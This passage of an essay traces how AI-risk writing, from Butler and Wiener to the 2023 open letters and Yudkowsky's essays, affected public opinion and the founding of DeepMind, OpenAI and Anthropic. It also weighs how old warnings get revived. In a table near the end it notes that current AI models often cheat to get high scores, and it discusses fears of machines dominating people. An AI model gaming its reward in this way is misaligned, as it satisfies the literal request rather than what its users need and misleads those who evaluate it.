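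The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. In 2021, 37% said they were more concerned. The figure was 38% in December 2022, 52% in summer 2023, 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came in the eight months when ChatGPT spread, OpenAI released GPT-4, and AI researchers signed two well-publicised open letters. The first letter, in March 2023, asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The second, in May, was a single sentence comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

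These polls cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of the letters. ChatGPT had been public for only about two weeks when Pew asked its question in December 2022, so the flat result does not show that ChatGPT had no effect. The letters would surely have attracted less attention a year earlier, when few people had used a system like the ones the signatories feared.

Essays seem to have had less effect by themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *Time*, which demanded a worldwide halt, prompted a reporter's question at a White House briefing. But it appeared just as the first open letter became public, and he had been making the same argument for almost twenty years. Pew asked its question in August 2024, two months after "Situational Awareness" came out, and again in June 2025, two months after "AI 2027". Both texts became famous among people who follow AI, but the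 national figure did not rise either time. This is only a rough test, because the question covers every kind of concern about AI and a change in one kind could go unnoticed.

Half the population can also be uneasy about AI while almost nobody considers it the most important issue. The survey that the "AI 2027" forecasters used in August 2026 showed no rise in AI among the public's main concerns. It may have been conducted too early to reflect the attack on Hugging Face that July, so the effect of a serious incident on public opinion remains uncertain.

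### The readers who started companies

A text can have a large effect without changing public opinion if a few of its readers have money or technical skill. Several founders and funders of the leading AI companies have described what they read.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has said that around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he formed his expectations about the arrival of AGI. He and his co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke in 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute, and met the investor Peter Thiel, who became one of DeepMind's first backers. Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, came to the subject through Yudkowsky's essays. He invested in DeepMind and in 2021 led the first large investment in Anthropic. Tallinn was worried about AI when he invested, and hoped investors who cared about safety could influence the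 companies.

Two of OpenAI's founders warned about AI in writing before the company existed. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and he also recommended Bostrom's book. That May he emailed Musk that he thought people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, in which case it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". They announced OpenAI that December.

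In 2023 Altman said on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky had spent most of the preceding years arguing that nobody should build AGI until people knew how to make it safe.

The messages of 2014 and 2015 are better evidence than the tweet of 2023, because their writers did not yet know what would become of the company. Altman may also have enjoyed crediting a critic in the tweet with having helped. But the early messages show only that the founders had read about the danger and took it seriously, at least in writing, which is less than Altman claimed in 2023. He gave a competitor as his reason for acting, as Szilard and Einstein did in their letter to Roosevelt.

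It is also unclear whether the companies depended on the essays. Neural networks began winning image recognition competitions in 2012, Google had bought DeepMind by early 2014, and other companies were rapidly hiring researchers. Someone would probably have built large language models without Bostrom or Yudkowsky. The essays may have had more influence on who built the models and on whether the people in charge talked about extinction while building them.

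### How old texts come back

People were already rediscovering old texts about machines when computers were new. In 1953 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, reread *Erewhon* and found its chapters on machines "disturbingly prophetic" (Gonçalves, 2024). In October 2026 the columnist Lessenberry, in *More Than a Century Ago, He Saw AI*, found similar foresight in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers wipe out mankind. The introduction to his paperback copy, printed in 1973, had already suggested that recent science might make the play more relevant than ever.

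If readers in 1953, 1973 and 2026 all feel that an old text has just come true, their feeling is weak evidence about the text and may be better evidence of how worried readers are about machines at the time.

Most writers who revive an old author do so to support a present warning. Lessenberry went to his bookshelf because Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, said that AI could destroy mankind within ten years. *‘I’m afraid, Dave’* (Lala, 2026), published in The Indian Express in February 2026, pairs *2001* with an essay on the dangers of AI by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei. Lala finds it "frankly unbelievable – and prophetic" that in 1968 Arthur C. Clarke imagined HAL, the talking computer that kills most of a spaceship's crew.

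*Passed the Turing Test* (2024) recounts that Marvin Minsky advised Clarke and the director Stanley Kubrick, and that in the novel HAL could pass Turing's test "with ease". HAL is therefore useful to historians of expectations as evidence of what a leading researcher found plausible in the 1960s, but for the same reason he cannot count as independent support for what AI researchers fear. Lala's argument relies on HAL's personality and crimes, but not on the prediction that a machine like him would be running a mission to Jupiter in 2001.

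Writers and institutions have used Turing's 1949 interview for several purposes. One sentence of it, "This is only a foretaste of what is to come", appears on the £50 note that the Bank of England issued in 2021, where it celebrates British science. McCarty (2021), in *a shadow and a foretaste*, gives the next sentence from The Times, in which Turing said that people needed experience with the machine before they could know its capabilities. Information Age's *Alan Turing’s nephew issues warning about artificial intelligence* puts the quotation above a modern warning. It omits the sentence about needing experience and misquotes Turing as saying that machines will one day "compute on equal terms", when he said "compete". A post for Oxford University Press (2018) uses some of the same material for the opposite purpose, to show that Turing was mocking such fears.

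Some people decide that a text is relevant before they have read it. *Newspaper articles about AI in The Times in 1949*, a message to a mailing list of internet researchers, asked for help finding the articles because they seemed "extremely pertinent to current debates about ChatGPT". The writer was at least looking for the originals, which most people who quote them have not done.

A magazine with a long archive also has reason to revive old articles because it owns them. Fortune's *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI* (2024) comes from a newsletter that promotes the magazine's back issues. The piece revives an October 1964 article in which a writer named Burck warned that computers would tempt people to give up "important decisions, including moral and social ones".

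Two magazines published the worry that AI would make moral decisions for people in 1964. U.S. News & World Report printed Norbert Wiener's version in February, and Fortune, a magazine for businessmen, published the same worry that year. Yet The Marginalian (2019) calls Wiener's *God & Golem, Inc.* prophetic and describes the notion as "lightyears ahead of its time in 1964". An old idea looks rarer than it was when the reader has met it in only one book. Similarly, *A Warning From the Past* (2025), a blog post, finds a 1958 review in The Nation "eerily prophetic", although newspapers had been printing stories about artificial brains for twelve years by then.

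Old warnings can also help to assign blame, since people who were warned have less of an excuse. In February 2026 The Irish Times published a column on OpenAI headlined *Few predicted just how deep AI’s race to the bottom would go*. The columnist cites Joseph Weizenbaum, who warned in 1976 against handing human problems to computers, and quotes the journalist Karen Hao's charge that OpenAI set off "the very race to the bottom that it had warned about". If OpenAI had warned of the race, at least one organisation predicted it, which sits uneasily with the headline. The charge against the company would be much milder if nobody had seen the problem coming. Editors often write newspaper headlines, so the contradiction may not be the columnist's fault.

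The column also includes a warning that did not last. At a computer congress in Dublin in 1986, a Swedish speaker argued that AI would cause particular problems for women because they preferred dealing with people to dealing with symbols. The columnist calls some of the suggestions made there "almost quaint". Few revivals of old warnings include a failed one next to a successful one, and the failed one here helps the reader more than the quotation from Weizenbaum does.

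Other writers revive old texts mainly for enjoyment. When Hackaday, a website for electronics hobbyists, returned to I. J. Good's 1965 paper in July 2026, its writer explained, "We love reading what smart people thought the future might be like." He didn't make fun of anyone or draw a lesson. He thought Good had not anticipated the modern chatbot, which is a reasonable view based on the 1965 paper alone. But Good had described something very like a chatbot in a 1962 essay that almost nobody revives.

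TechRadar's *What will people do in the year 2050* revisits an interview that Kurzweil gave to the magazine Computerworld in 1991. Some of it holds up well. Kurzweil said that once a machine could read one book, it could read every book ever published, and developers have since trained language models on enormous collections of text. He also said that most software would be intelligent by the end of the 1990s, but TechRadar's writer illustrates this with today's software, about 25 years after that deadline. Kurzweil expected people to widen AI's abilities by joining separate systems for speech, language and decisions. Companies instead achieved most of that breadth by training single models on very broad data. The article does not mention his disputed record as a forecaster.

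### Wiener the prophet and Wiener the alarmist

The last use of old warnings is to show that people always panic about new technology. Louis Anslow runs Pessimists Archive, a project meant to "jog our collective memories" about the hysteria and moral panic that new inventions provoke. His subjects include a campaign against artificial ice. In June 2023, soon after the open letters, he published there *The Original AI Doomer*, the article that Freethink later reprinted.

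Anslow argues, roughly, that Wiener was a leading expert, like the people who warn about AI now. Newspapers took him seriously and IBM's specialist contradicted him, much as newspapers and companies do now. According to Anslow, "Wiener's prophecies didn't come true", and neither did Butler's. He ends by saying that this time, like last time, it is different, and he clearly means the reader to doubt it.

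Histories of AI risk cite Wiener to argue the opposite. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline includes him among the early thinkers who saw the danger. The implied argument is that the worry must have some basis in how such machines work, since a founder of the field reached the same conclusion long before it was fashionable or funded. A reader of Anslow's article made this case in a comment. The reader wrote that people have foreseen these consequences for a long time, which suggests that the concern is grounded, and that Wiener's generation had merely underestimated how hard the machines would be to build.

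Both sides speak of Wiener's predictions as if they stood or fell together. They do better or worse depending on which one is meant.

| Wiener's claim | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Machines will do what people ask, not what they ought to ask (1949) | True of current AI models, which often cheat to get a high score |
| Unemployment will make the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke" (1950) | Has not happened, though he gave the new machines ten to twenty years to come into their own |
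| A machine told to win a war may win "on points" and ruin the country (1949 and 1960) | Nobody is known to have given a machine that decision |
| Machines that become capable enough may come to dominate people (1960) | Cannot yet be judged |
| Machines will beat their makers at chess as well as draughts (1964) | True |
| Computers will use memory made of substances like genes within about a decade (1964) | Wrong |

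Lloyd (2019), in *Possible Minds*, calls Wiener's 1950 book both "remarkably prescient" and "remarkably wrong", and the table supports both judgments. Anslow is right about Wiener's unemployment forecast, though others have tried to defend it. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015) suggested that robots were finally destroying jobs faster than they created them, so that "maybe Norbert wasn't so far off after all". American unemployment was then about 5% and fell to 3.5% over the next four years, compared with about 25% in the worst year of the 1930s.

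Anslow is wrong that none of Wiener's prophecies came true. He quotes Wiener's line about machines doing what people ask and calls it familiar from today's debate, but he doesn't consider that it might be familiar because developers now encounter the problem in practice.

The lack of disaster so far is evidence against the claim about machines in control, but its strength depends largely on which years count as a test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that if the warning is right, disaster has a 2% chance of happening in each year after sufficiently capable machines exist, and that if it is wrong, disaster never happens. If such machines had existed since 1960 and the warning were right, the chance of 66 years without disaster would be only 26% (0.98^66), and the evidence would favour Anslow by almost four to one. If they have existed only since 2023, the chance of three years without disaster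 is 94%, so the lack of disaster is almost no evidence against the warning. The second calculation is fairer because Wiener made his warning conditional on machines "at a higher and higher psychological level".

This defence makes a warning hard to test. If the warning applies only to future machines, a defender can always say, however many years pass without the predicted harm, that the machines are still not capable enough. The warning becomes testable only if people name the required capability in advance. Wiener did not, but today's forecasters more often do, for example by defining an automated coder.

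Historians of AI risk lean too heavily on Wiener's authority. Despite his standing, he made errors about jobs and computer memory, and Arthur Samuel, who disagreed with him about machines, had built a learning program. Wiener also did not reach his conclusion independently. He opened his 1960 article with Butler, whom Turing, Shannon and the monk who wrote to The Times had also read, so a timeline that lists them all has fewer separate discoveries than entries. Wiener's argument about badly chosen goals can be checked against today's systems without knowing who made it, which is a better reason to cite him than his fame.

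Anslow's collection has the opposite bias. He looks for alarms that now seem silly, while the compilers of risk timelines look for alarms that now seem wise, so neither method can show how often alarms are right. Some of his examples of panic are also doubtful. One of his pieces concerns a "war on fake photos" in 1912, and it is not obviously foolish to worry about fake images in 2026.

Both sides also leave out what Wiener told U.S. News & World Report a month before he died, that thinking robots taking over the earth was science fiction unless people got into the habit of leaving everything to "Tin Mike". In his account, the danger depends on how many decisions people hand over and whether they can still take them back. Presenting him as a prophet, as the timelines do, or as an alarmist, as the archive pieces do, doesn't help anyone count those decisions.
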